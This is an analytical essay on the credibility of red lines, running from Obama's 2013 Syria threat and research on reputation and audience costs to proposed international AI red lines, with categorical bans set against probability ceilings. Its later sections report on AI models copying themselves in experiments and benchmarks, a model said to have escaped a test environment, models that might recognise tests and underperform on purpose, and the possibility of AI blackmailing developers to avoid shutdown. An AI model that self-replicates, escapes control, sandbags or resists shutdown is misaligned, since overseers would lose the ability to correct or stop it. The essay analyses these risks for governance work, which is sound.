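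Berlin is a better test because Soviet power gave Western officials reason to take threats seriously despite the Soviet record. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly threatened the Western position in the city and then backed down. If governments judged threats by past conduct, Western officials should have worried less after each retreat. Press found that the retreats had little effect on their view of his resolve.

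Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, studied the crises that led up to the First World War and those around the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes his conclusion that leaders did worry about their reputations but that the worries "were often mistaken". Mercer argues that people explain an adversary's unwelcome acts by character and his welcome ones by circumstances, and that only a judgment about character helps them predict what he will do next time. Opponents therefore see an adversary who stands firm as tough, but if he backs down they attribute it to his circumstances, so he rarely gets a reputation for weakness.

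In 2013, Obama faced opposition to striking Syria in the British Parliament, in Congress and in American polls. A Russian official who reasoned as Mercer expects would have concluded that these circumstances constrained him. That conclusion would have been little help in predicting what he or a successor would do in another crisis with public support.

Obama came to share much of this scepticism. Brands and colleagues quote his remark that "dropping bombs on someone to prove that you're willing" to do so is about the worst reason to use force. Chollet compared Washington's concern for credibility to nineteenth-century duelling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Credibility Counts*, which criticises the comparison as contemptuous of a serious idea.

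The best reply to Press is that leaders do look at power and interests, but they have to work out what another government's interests are, and a government will always say that it cares. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in War on the Rocks that past conduct is one of the main clues. When Argentina's junta was deciding whether to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would not fight for them. He based this on Britain's record since the Suez crisis of 1956 and its willingness to abandon British subjects in Rhodesia. Once the invasion had begun, Argentine officials said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis would therefore find discussion of Britain's interests but not of its reputation, even though the judgment about its interests had come from its reputation.

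This weakens Press's evidence more than it supports a rival theory. It explains why leaders might not mention the past during a crisis, but one would also expect them not to mention it if the past didn't matter. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to look at the period before a crisis, when a government is deciding whom to challenge.

### What happened to states that backed down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did this statistically, using a catalogue of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and shows of force to fighting. For each year and each pair of countries, they recorded whether the first had started a dispute with the second and, separately, whether the second had started one with the first. A country that yielded in a dispute without using force received a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year. The score then fell by 0.1 each year, reaching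 zero a decade later.

They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances and type of government. They also controlled for the country's number of disputes over the previous ten years, since a country that is often in disputes has more occasions both to yield and to attract challengers. The table gives their main estimates.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
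| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than double |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the country it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory, counting only new territorial challenges | More than fifteen times |
| Yielded over something else, counting only new territorial challenges | No clear effect |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

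The second row matters most for the argument about Syria because it covers countries that had no part in the original dispute. They also became more likely to challenge the state that had yielded, though by much less than the country it had yielded to. The finding about territory limits this result, since states that yielded over land attracted further claims on their land, while states that yielded over other matters did not clearly do so.

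Twice the usual chance of a dispute is still small, because in most years most countries start no dispute with most others. A country may also yield because it has become weak in ways the data don't measure, and attract challengers for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries only with itself over time, and past yielding still predicts new challenges. Their result may not apply to 2013 at all. They left compromises out of the bad-reputation score because an onlooker could read a compromise either way, and Obama gave up his strike in exchange for most of the arsenal.

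A reply in War on the Rocks rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country in order to coerce another, but accepts that its record probably influences potential adversaries. One critic had gone much further and called reputation an illusion. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, also describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and argues that it is more useful to study when it matters. The evidence supports this position. The figures make it hard to maintain either that onlookers never learn from a retreat or, as Schelling did, that a country has a single reputation staked everywhere at once.

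### Do voters punish empty threats?

Audience costs can make a threat believable only if voters mind when a leader doesn't carry it out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this directly with experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in which the leader either made a threat and then backed down or stayed out from the start. They disapproved more of the leader who backed down under a wide range of conditions, and more still if he had escalated further before retreating. Those who disapproved tended to mention his inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence. Researchers who ran an audience-cost experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States found the effect in all seven countries, so it isn't limited to Americans.

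Other experiments suggest that this result is less useful to a president who wants to commit himself to a threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans a similar story but let the president explain himself. Snyder and Borghard report that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when he can point to new information that made backing down prudent. Reagan's administration had such an excuse when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviets were not sending MiG fighters there, and Obama had one in Lavrov's telephone call. If a leader can usually find such an excuse, a foreign government has less reason to think that his public statements bind him.

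Voters who rate a leader lower for making an empty threat than for saying nothing may object to the retreat or to the threat of force itself. Kertzer and Brutger separated these two objections in an experiment, reported in *Two Types of Audience Costs*, and found that people punish leaders for both.

The difference matters because only a penalty for retreating gives a leader a reason to carry out a threat. In the example used earlier, a strike would do the president 10 units of harm and a public retreat 11, of which 5 were audience costs, so he would strike. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 units are punishment for making the threat, which he suffers whether he strikes or retreats. Striking now does him 12 units of harm and backing down 11, so he backs down, and a target that understands his voters will expect him to.

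*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* adds that voters who care about consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Many leaders who draw a red line have also promised to avoid a new war. Carrying out the threat would break that promise, so it is unclear which choice these voters would reward.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that much of this happens outside surveys. A questionnaire draws respondents' attention to the broken threat, whereas in real life it is one news story among many. They reviewed the crises since 1945 in a standard catalogue and closely studied those that should fit the theory, where a democracy issued a clear ultimatum or the public seemed to care about national honour. The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956, when, by their account, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish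 it.

As proof, they looked for a case in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not using it. They found none. Where leaders did suffer for backing down, voters had usually wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat, so their anger could have been about the policy rather than the unfulfilled threat. According to an encyclopedia entry titled *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises also found no evidence of audience costs.

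Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy punishment will avoid making threats they may not keep, so the punishment could strongly influence leaders even if it hardly ever occurs. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and what happens to them afterwards can be observed. They also find, as Reiter does, that leaders prefer vague commitments, which leave voters little to punish.

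The experimental and historical findings are compatible. Voters dislike an empty threat when asked about it, but so weakly that a good excuse, or agreement with the retreat, can cancel the dislike. In 2013 Obama retreated after threatening force that the public opposed. This was close to the situation Snyder and Borghard had in mind, and if audience costs were strong, they should have shown up there.

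### From Damascus to Crimea

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Crimean peninsula in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. The seizure came less than six months after Obama put off the strikes on Syria, and many commentators linked the two events. A weak version of the claim is that Syria was one of several things that made Putin think he could act without much risk. A strong version is that he would have held back if Obama had bombed Assad.

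The best evidence would be a record, made before the decision to seize Crimea, in which Putin or one of his advisers cited Syria as a reason to expect a weak American response. Harvey and Mitton can show what Saddam Hussein thought of American resolve because captured Iraqi records preserve his own words. These suggest that he drew on the 1991 war and expected the Americans to avoid casualties. The Kremlin's files, however, are closed. A change in Russian plans for Crimea soon after September 2013 would also support the claim, but nobody outside the Russian government can date those plans with confidence.

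Putin's public account suggests that events in Ukraine, rather than Syria, prompted him to take Crimea. In a Russian television documentary broadcast in March 2015, he said he had ordered work on taking Crimea at the end of an all-night meeting on 22–23 February 2014. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, whom Moscow supported, had just fled Kyiv after months of protests. Putin also said he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. If that is true, he hadn't concluded from Syria that the West would never fight. But he was speaking a year later, to an audience he wanted to impress.

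Russia would have had a motive to seize Crimea even if the United States had enforced its red line in Syria. Russia's Black Sea Fleet was based there, at Sevastopol, and the new government in Kyiv wanted closer ties with the West. The United States had no alliance with Ukraine and had not threatened to fight for it. Russia had also invaded another neighbour, Georgia, in August 2008, when George W. Bush was president and had well over 100,000 soldiers in Iraq, so Putin can't have thought him reluctant to use force.

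The statistical evidence gives little support to the claim that the American retreat over Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured later challenges to the country that had backed down, but Russia's target in 2014 was Ukraine. They also found that backing down over an issue other than territory, as the United States did, had no clear effect on later territorial disputes. The arguments of those who believe in reputation are also in some tension. Harvey and Mitton's argument requires Putin to have taken Obama's threat seriously in September 2013, while the Crimea argument requires him to have learned that same month that such threats were hollow. He could have believed the threat on the 9th and changed his mind after watching Congress for another week, but he would then have learned a lesson about Congress.

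Russia's intervention in Syria in September 2015 is a closer match, since it involved the same war and the same government. Stephen Sestanovich, a former American diplomat, argued that if Obama had destroyed Assad's air force in 2013, Putin would never have intervened, because he would have worried about taking on the United States. The American Conservative's *The ‘Credibility’ Argument Isn’t Credible* calls this a "remarkably bad defense" of the idea. Obama had planned only a small strike. Destroying the air force would also have changed the war itself, as well as Putin's opinion of Obama, by leaving Assad much weaker and the Americans much more involved. Putin might have stayed out for those reasons, or intervened sooner to save an ally.

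Brands and colleagues see adversaries probing American positions in the South China Sea, the Baltic region and the Middle East. But they blame the shrinking American military lead as well as doubts about American resolve, and Press would expect the shrinking lead alone to lead to such probing. At most, Syria may have made some of these governments a little bolder, but no evidence so far shows that it changed what any of them did.

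### Whose reputation is it?

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an unanswered crossing damages only the reputation of the leader who let it pass or also that of the state. Brands and colleagues think Khrushchev bullied John F. Kennedy at their Vienna summit in 1961 because Kennedy had seemed irresolute over the failed invasion of Cuba that spring. If reputation belongs to the leader, a new president starts afresh, and Trump was establishing his own reputation when he hit Shayrat in his eleventh week, rather than repairing the one Obama had left the state. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared countries whose leader had since left office with countries where the leader was still in power, and found no statistical difference in how often others challenged them. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth studied the question through survey experiments, and scholars now mostly accept that both leaders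 and states have reputations.

The lesson could also apply only to a type of issue or a particular opponent, as the finding about territory suggests. Mitton thinks Schelling meant something like this. Schelling wrote about the Americans and the Soviets because they were in what he called a continuous negotiation, where each side knew it would face the other again and any concession would affect the next round. Harvey and Mitton cite an argument by George Downs and Michael Jones that a failure in Kosovo would not have damaged NATO's promise to defend Western Europe. Such a failure would have given reason to worry only to small countries that thought they mattered to NATO about as much as Kosovo did.

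A group of states that has just agreed on a limit has no shared record. If Press is right, this hardly matters, because a target will consider whether the members can hurt it and whether they care enough to do so. A new group of powerful and frightened governments could then be credible from the first day. If past conduct does matter, the target will have to judge the group by its members' separate records on similar questions, and the group's first test will affect its credibility far more than any later one.

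An unanswered crossing can weaken later threats more when the group making them has no record. Suppose the target thinks the group is either firm, and answers nine crossings in ten, or hollow, and answers one in ten. With no record to go on, the target gives each possibility an even chance, so it expects a response half the time. After one unanswered crossing, it should put the chance that the group is firm at 10 percent and the chance of a response next time at 18 percent. If a long record had made the target 95 percent sure that the group was firm, the same failure would have lowered the expected chance of a response from 86 percent to about 64 percent.

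In the starting case described earlier, a chance of response above about 35 percent was enough to deter. After one failure, the group with a long record would still be above that figure, while the new group would have fallen well below it.

Mercer's theory is somewhat reassuring for the new group, since opponents may blame a retreat on circumstances and expect those to change. But the circumstance that stops a group from responding is often its own decision rule. After Russia vetoed sanctions over Syria's chlorine attacks in February 2017, Assad could discount later Security Council threats without judging the Council's character, because Russia would still have its veto.

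## The case that categorical AI limits give clearer triggers

If the credibility of a new group's later threats depends mostly on its first test, the group should pick a trigger that leaves little to argue about. Supporters of categorical AI limits think a ban on a named act is the best candidate, because the act either happened or it didn't, and outsiders can recognise it.

In the Syrian case, quantity stopped mattering when the Security Council's "any use" replaced Obama's "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. A probability ceiling for AI would make quantity matter again, in a form that is harder to measure, because nobody can count a one in ten thousand chance of a million deaths. Even after the Ghouta attack, when governments could study videos and count bodies, their death tolls differed about fivefold.

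A violator also finds it harder to explain away crossing a categorical limit. Under the "any use" wording, Assad could deny that gas had been used or blame the rebels, but he could not argue that the amount was too small to count. A developer accused of exceeding a ceiling, by contrast, could dispute the assessors' model, their data and their choice of experts. Still, a clear trigger removes only one of the excuses for inaction. Assad kept dropping chlorine under the clearer wording, and Russia's veto shielded him from the Security Council.

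Categorical limits also help targets that intend to comply. A state that has kept machines out of its launch decisions knows it is complying, and it will stay in compliance if it changes nothing. A developer subject to a ceiling could change nothing and still be in breach if assessors revised their estimate. Pauly's assurance dilemma would then be severe, since restraint would not reliably protect the developer from punishment.

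### Why states might converge on a simple rule

Schelling made the classic argument for simple limits in the 1950s, when he considered why the armies in Europe in the Second World War had not used gas on each other. They could have settled on many partial limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have suited both sides. But "some gas", he wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances", whereas "no gas" needs no explanation. Enemies who can barely communicate will settle on the same limit only if it stands out from the alternatives, as "no gas" does.

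A ban on AI control of nuclear launch is clearly distinct from other possible limits. If the limit were instead a maximum probability of catastrophe, there would be no obvious reason to choose one in ten thousand over one in five thousand or one in twenty thousand. Negotiators could pick a round number, as governments do for speed limits, but they would also have to agree on which catastrophe it covers, over how many years, and who estimates the probability.

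The same simplicity should help when governments decide together whether a crossing has happened. Suppose five governments must all agree, each judging independently. If each has a 95 percent chance of recognising a banned act, all five will recognise it 77 percent of the time. If each has only a 70 percent chance of concluding that a dangerous system is above the ceiling, all five will do so 17 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and they overstate the advantage of categorical limits, because real governments share evidence and persuade one another. If only three of the five must agree, the chances rise to over 99 percent and 84 percent, and most of the advantage disappears. Clarity therefore matters most when a group needs unanimity or gives its members vetoes.

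### Who has proposed such limits

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW while it removed Syria's declared chemicals. They urged governments to agree on red lines for AI "by the end of 2026", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They offer examples but endorse none, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Under their suggested timetable, however, governments would only invite or launch negotiations by the end of 2026.

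Some of the examples go back to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing between leading Chinese and Western scientists. They proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Nor should any system "unduly increase its power and influence", substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. A fifth limit forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four. The scientists also suggested a penalty of sorts, which was to admit a country's AI to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met the common standard.

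In his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to unite, "at a minimum", around "agreed red lines", with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He came close to naming one when he said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

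Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower proposal to the Security Council on 23 September, at what Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reported was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei wanted to begin with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This order follows Schelling's logic because it puts the easiest stopping place first. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also proposed common testing standards and systems for checking what frontier models can do and whether states are keeping their commitments.

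The organisers of the *Global Call* held six workshops in five countries and see signs of convergence in the results. The same six areas of risk came up each time, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is weak evidence, because people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines may already share the same worries. The participants also agreed on subjects, but not on the wording a red line would need to trigger a response.

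### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any binding international limit of these kinds for advanced AI that specifies how to respond if it is crossed. The *Global Call*'s deadline is less than four weeks away.

The *Global Call* cites some weaker or narrower commitments, including the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright within the EU, and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states adopted. The Act binds companies and public bodies, but the recommendation is not binding. Neither commits governments to act when a foreign state crosses the line.

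The closest thing to a shared international limit on AI is the principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of these weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign it. Two months later, however, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, described this as the first such agreement between the two powers. "All actions" could include planning, targeting and early warning, while the later wording covers one decision. The simpler rule may have been easier to accept, although Xi may also have preferred a bargain with Washington to a text that sixty other countries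 had approved.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the 2024 statement with easing fears that major powers might automate nuclear launch. The statement did this without threatening a response, so it may be useful as reassurance even though it is not a red line in the sense used here.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the channel does not prohibit anything. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are vaguer. People can argue about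 which operations are "major", and a junior officer who watches a screen is arguably "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

A wider agreement looks distant. Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same week in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. If they do as he asks, they will finish almost a year after the *Global Call*'s deadline.

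### Four limits and the facts that would show a crossing

Whether a categorical limit gives a clear trigger depends on what someone could observe. The table applies this test to four limits from the proposals.

| Limit | Fact that would count as a crossing | Who could see it first | Before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | A launch system in which no person has to give the order | The state's own officers and engineers | Before, for insiders; for foreigners, perhaps only after a launch |
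| No unauthorised self-replication | A copy of the model running where nobody authorised it | The developer, or the owner of the machine | Perhaps before serious damage, but after the copy exists |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | A record of the system giving a weapon-maker usable help | The company that runs the model | Before, if someone reads the record in time; otherwise after an attack |
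| No system that people can't shut down | A system that keeps running after its operator orders it to stop | The operator | Before, in a test; otherwise once control has gone |

The nuclear limit is the clearest on paper and probably the hardest for foreigners to check. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the chain of authority behind it, and no nuclear power will want to show that to inspectors. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating a system called Perimeter, which could pass on a retaliatory launch order after the country's leaders were dead. Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker, so it may not have crossed the line, but most outsiders couldn't have asked whether it did until the American public learned of it in 1993. Even a launch would not show whether a country had crossed the line, because foreigners would see the missiles but not who or what had ordered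 them.

Self-replication leaves better traces. A large model takes up a lot of storage and needs expensive chips to run, so a copy on a rented machine produces files, network traffic and a bill. But private companies hold these traces, and the developer has a strong interest in dealing with the matter quietly. A foreign government would probably hear of it only if the copies spread or an employee talked.

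It is hard to decide what counts as helping someone with weapons of mass destruction. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI, lists three properties of an enforceable limit. The forbidden behaviour should be clear and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and forbidden everywhere. Giving advice about these weapons is obviously unacceptable, but Russell and his co-authors concede that a ban on it struggles to be clear and measurable, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge. A page on growing bacteria, for example, might teach a layman a great deal but be of no use to a microbiologist.

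The company that runs a model can at least monitor users' requests. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons, so it had seen requests that looked like a crossing. But an expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* warned that the same abilities could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate. If the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public, users can run it on their own machines, where no company can see their requests.

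Amodei's ban applies to the person who uses the AI, so nobody has to decide how much help is too much. But the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any method. A state's secret anthrax programme would be a violation whether or not AI played a part, and having to prove that it did could only slow investigators down. A new ban would add a trigger mainly if it also applied to developers, and then someone would have to decide what counts as too much help. Finding such a programme is also an unsolved problem. In September 2025, Trump promised the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

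The shutdown limit has two versions, which differ as triggers. The *Global Call*'s organisers would ban developers from building a system that people can't immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of it. Read literally, this might cover every model whose weights are public, because no one can switch off all the copies. The organisers base the limit on the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, but that text creates a duty to shut a system down once people can no longer ensure control of it. The duty is easier to check, because the owner either switches the system off or doesn't, but it begins only when control is already in doubt.

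The other limits involve the same trade-off. Limits on acts are fairly clear, but evidence of a breach tends to come late. To get earlier warning, the Beijing scientists based most of their limits on what a system is "able" to do. A system can cross such a limit without doing anything, so nobody can observe the crossing, and outsiders have to infer it from tests. This weakens the argument that categorical limits are clear because a banned act either happened or didn't.

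### Has a model already copied itself?

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues that self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. It contrasts this with "power-seeking", where a tester has to decide whether a system that asks for more computing power is seeking power or just doing its job. Self-replication ought therefore to be an easy case, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether models have already crossed this line.

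In December 2024 Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models with public weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had replicated themselves. The researchers gave each model software for running commands on a computer and told it to make a copy of itself. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate live copy of the model, which happened in 50 percent of trials with Meta's model and 90 percent with Alibaba's. In a second study, in 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google had meanwhile rated the risk of self-replication from their leading models at the lowest level.

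One can accept all these results and still deny that any model crossed the line. The weights were already on the machine, so the models did not have to steal them. Copying a folder and starting a program is routine work for a computer. Most importantly, the researchers had asked for the copy, and the Beijing limit forbids copying without human approval. Pan and his colleagues could answer that the limit covers what a system is able to do, and that a model that copies itself when told to is plainly able to. More trials won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "able" and "approval" mean.

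Britain's AI Security Institute defined the capability more strictly. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks it published in April 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, extracting the weights from the developer, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running for a long time. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and extract poorly guarded weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, but that they were improving quickly.

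Those failures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Amodei told the Security Council that AI could barely write a line of code four years ago and now writes most of the code at Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Escaping is only one step in replication, but it is one of the harder ones. The *Global Call*'s organisers quote a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which the median forecast date for models able to replicate and spread across the internet was 2027.

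Whether models have crossed the limit by 2026 therefore depends on its wording. If it forbids any system that can copy its own files and start them running when asked, models crossed it two years ago, and no government responded. If it forbids a system that can escape a well-guarded developer and keep its copies running while people try to delete them, none of these results shows that a model has crossed it. If governments had adopted the Beijing wording in 2024, they would have argued about what "able" means the first time they had to apply it.

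The word "significantly" causes similar trouble in the *Global Call*, whose version of the limit covers systems capable of "significantly improving themselves". A developer whose model finds a way to speed up its own training by 5 percent could argue that this is or isn't significant. A categorical limit with such a word in it depends on someone's estimate, which is what critics object to in the ceiling, and it gives no number to compare the estimate with.

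### Writing the test into the limit

Supporters of categorical limits can reply that negotiators should do the judging in advance, by tying the limit to a specified test. A treaty could ban the release of any model that completes all four parts of a replication test run by a named institute with agreed tools and a fixed number of attempts. The test result would then establish as a matter of fact whether the limit had been crossed. *AI governance through global red lines* describes a way of setting such a limit, in which experts first mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, and then work through cases until little remains in between.

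Companies have already tried to put a number on "significantly". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook on dangerous capabilities, sets one threshold at a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but they would be arguing about a published figure, and a government that wanted to ignore a crossing would have to justify dismissing that figure.

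The main advantage of a categorical limit is that governments can agree on the test before they know whose model will fail it, when all of them have some reason to make it fair. Once a model has failed, the country whose company built it has a strong reason to find fault with the test.

A test can still measure the wrong thing. Developers may train their models on similar tasks, or a model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, the danger that the Beijing scientists' fifth limit addresses. A fixed test may also forbid something harmless. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and far more capable models have since been on sale for years. If a treaty had banned everything stronger than GPT-2, governments would soon have had to punish a crossing that hardly anyone thought mattered. They would probably have let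 it pass, which would have made their next threat somewhat less credible.

A state or company could refuse the test, but a treaty can count refusal as a crossing, and refusal is easy to see. This fits Martin and Kelly's view in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. The Beijing scientists went further and wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. The trigger would then be missing or inadequate proof, so governments could act before any harm occurred.

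A strict version of this rule would put almost every developer in breach. The OECD essay considers whether developers can prove today that their language models will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". It accepts this consequence because nuclear regulators also demand levels of safety that an operator may not yet know how to reach. But if every leading developer is in breach on the first day, some governments will have to respond to violations by their own companies, and a target could reasonably doubt that they will do so.

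The pass mark also has to be a number. Zero successes is the natural choice, for Schelling's reasons, but its meaning depends on how many attempts the institute makes. A model that can replicate itself in 3 percent of attempts has a 54 percent chance of recording no successes in 20 attempts, and about a 5 percent chance in 100. Negotiators who write "no successes in 100 attempts" into a treaty create a categorical rule, but by choosing 100 they also decide how high a replication rate they are willing to risk missing.

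## The case that a probability ceiling can trigger a response

Supporters of a probability ceiling would openly state the highest tolerated probability of the catastrophe that governments fear, instead of setting a limit on a test result. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a number a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They write mainly for companies and national regulators, but most of their reasoning also applies to an agreement between states.

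Regulators of other dangerous industries already use probability ceilings. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

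### What the rule has to specify

Suppose a group of states agrees that the chance of AI causing a million deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Before that limit can trigger a response, the states have to settle what counts as AI causing the deaths, which systems the limit covers, who estimates the risk, and what happens if the estimate exceeds the limit.

Causation is hard to establish because a model might be only one of many things an attack needed to succeed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects, so it would count harm from a terrorist's use of a model but not harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the increase that AI brings. But developers measure that increase from different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems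 in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that some compare a new model with their own previous one and others with their competitors' models, and they warn that total risk can rise unnoticed this way. If each generation of models could add just under 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk, twenty generations would bring the total to nearly 1 in 500 even if every developer complied with the threshold.

A ceiling's strictness also depends on the period it covers. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 over ten years is about ten times as strict as the same ceiling over one year. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months would suit the business cycle, but a twelve-month period would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

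The number of systems also matters. Fifty systems that each just met the annual ceiling would together carry a risk of about 1 in 200 a year. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that most discussion concerns individual companies' procedures, although society is accepting the combined risk from all of them. States that wanted to cap the total would have to divide it among developers or countries, which would mean negotiating over market share as much as safety.

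Existing rules differ too widely to give negotiators much help in choosing the figure. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set that limit at 1 in a billion a year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has testified that for human extinction, people would accept a chance closer to 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

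Someone then has to estimate the probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered who or what could do this. Specialists who also understand AI are scarce, and general forecasters may lack technical knowledge. Some researchers have tried prompting AI models to act as experts, but a model would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself.

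In most industries, the company then compares its estimate with the threshold and, if the estimate is too high, adds safety measures and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues add that a developer with a high estimate could have to notify a regulator, who might have a veto, or run further tests with outsiders involved. An international red line would need another stage, in which other states restrict trade or chip supplies if the developer's government lets the system run anyway.

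### What a ceiling can do that a list can't

A probability ceiling isn't tied to a list of forbidden acts, so assessors could add a newly discovered danger to their estimate at once. Under a categorical limit, states would have to negotiate a new prohibition while the dangerous system was in use.

A ceiling also works better when feared dangers turn out to be imaginary, such as those once feared from GPT-2. Assessors could have lowered their estimates as they gained experience with such models, without any change to the treaty. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a threshold doesn't lock in particular safety measures too early and leaves developers free to find cheaper ways of reducing the risk.

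Some of this breadth is illusory, because the estimate includes only the routes that somebody has modelled, even though the rule may cover every route. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods might therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is above the ceiling, but not that it is below it. Assessors could add an allowance for unmodelled routes, but nobody can say how large it should be, and a developer pushed over the ceiling by the allowance would object.

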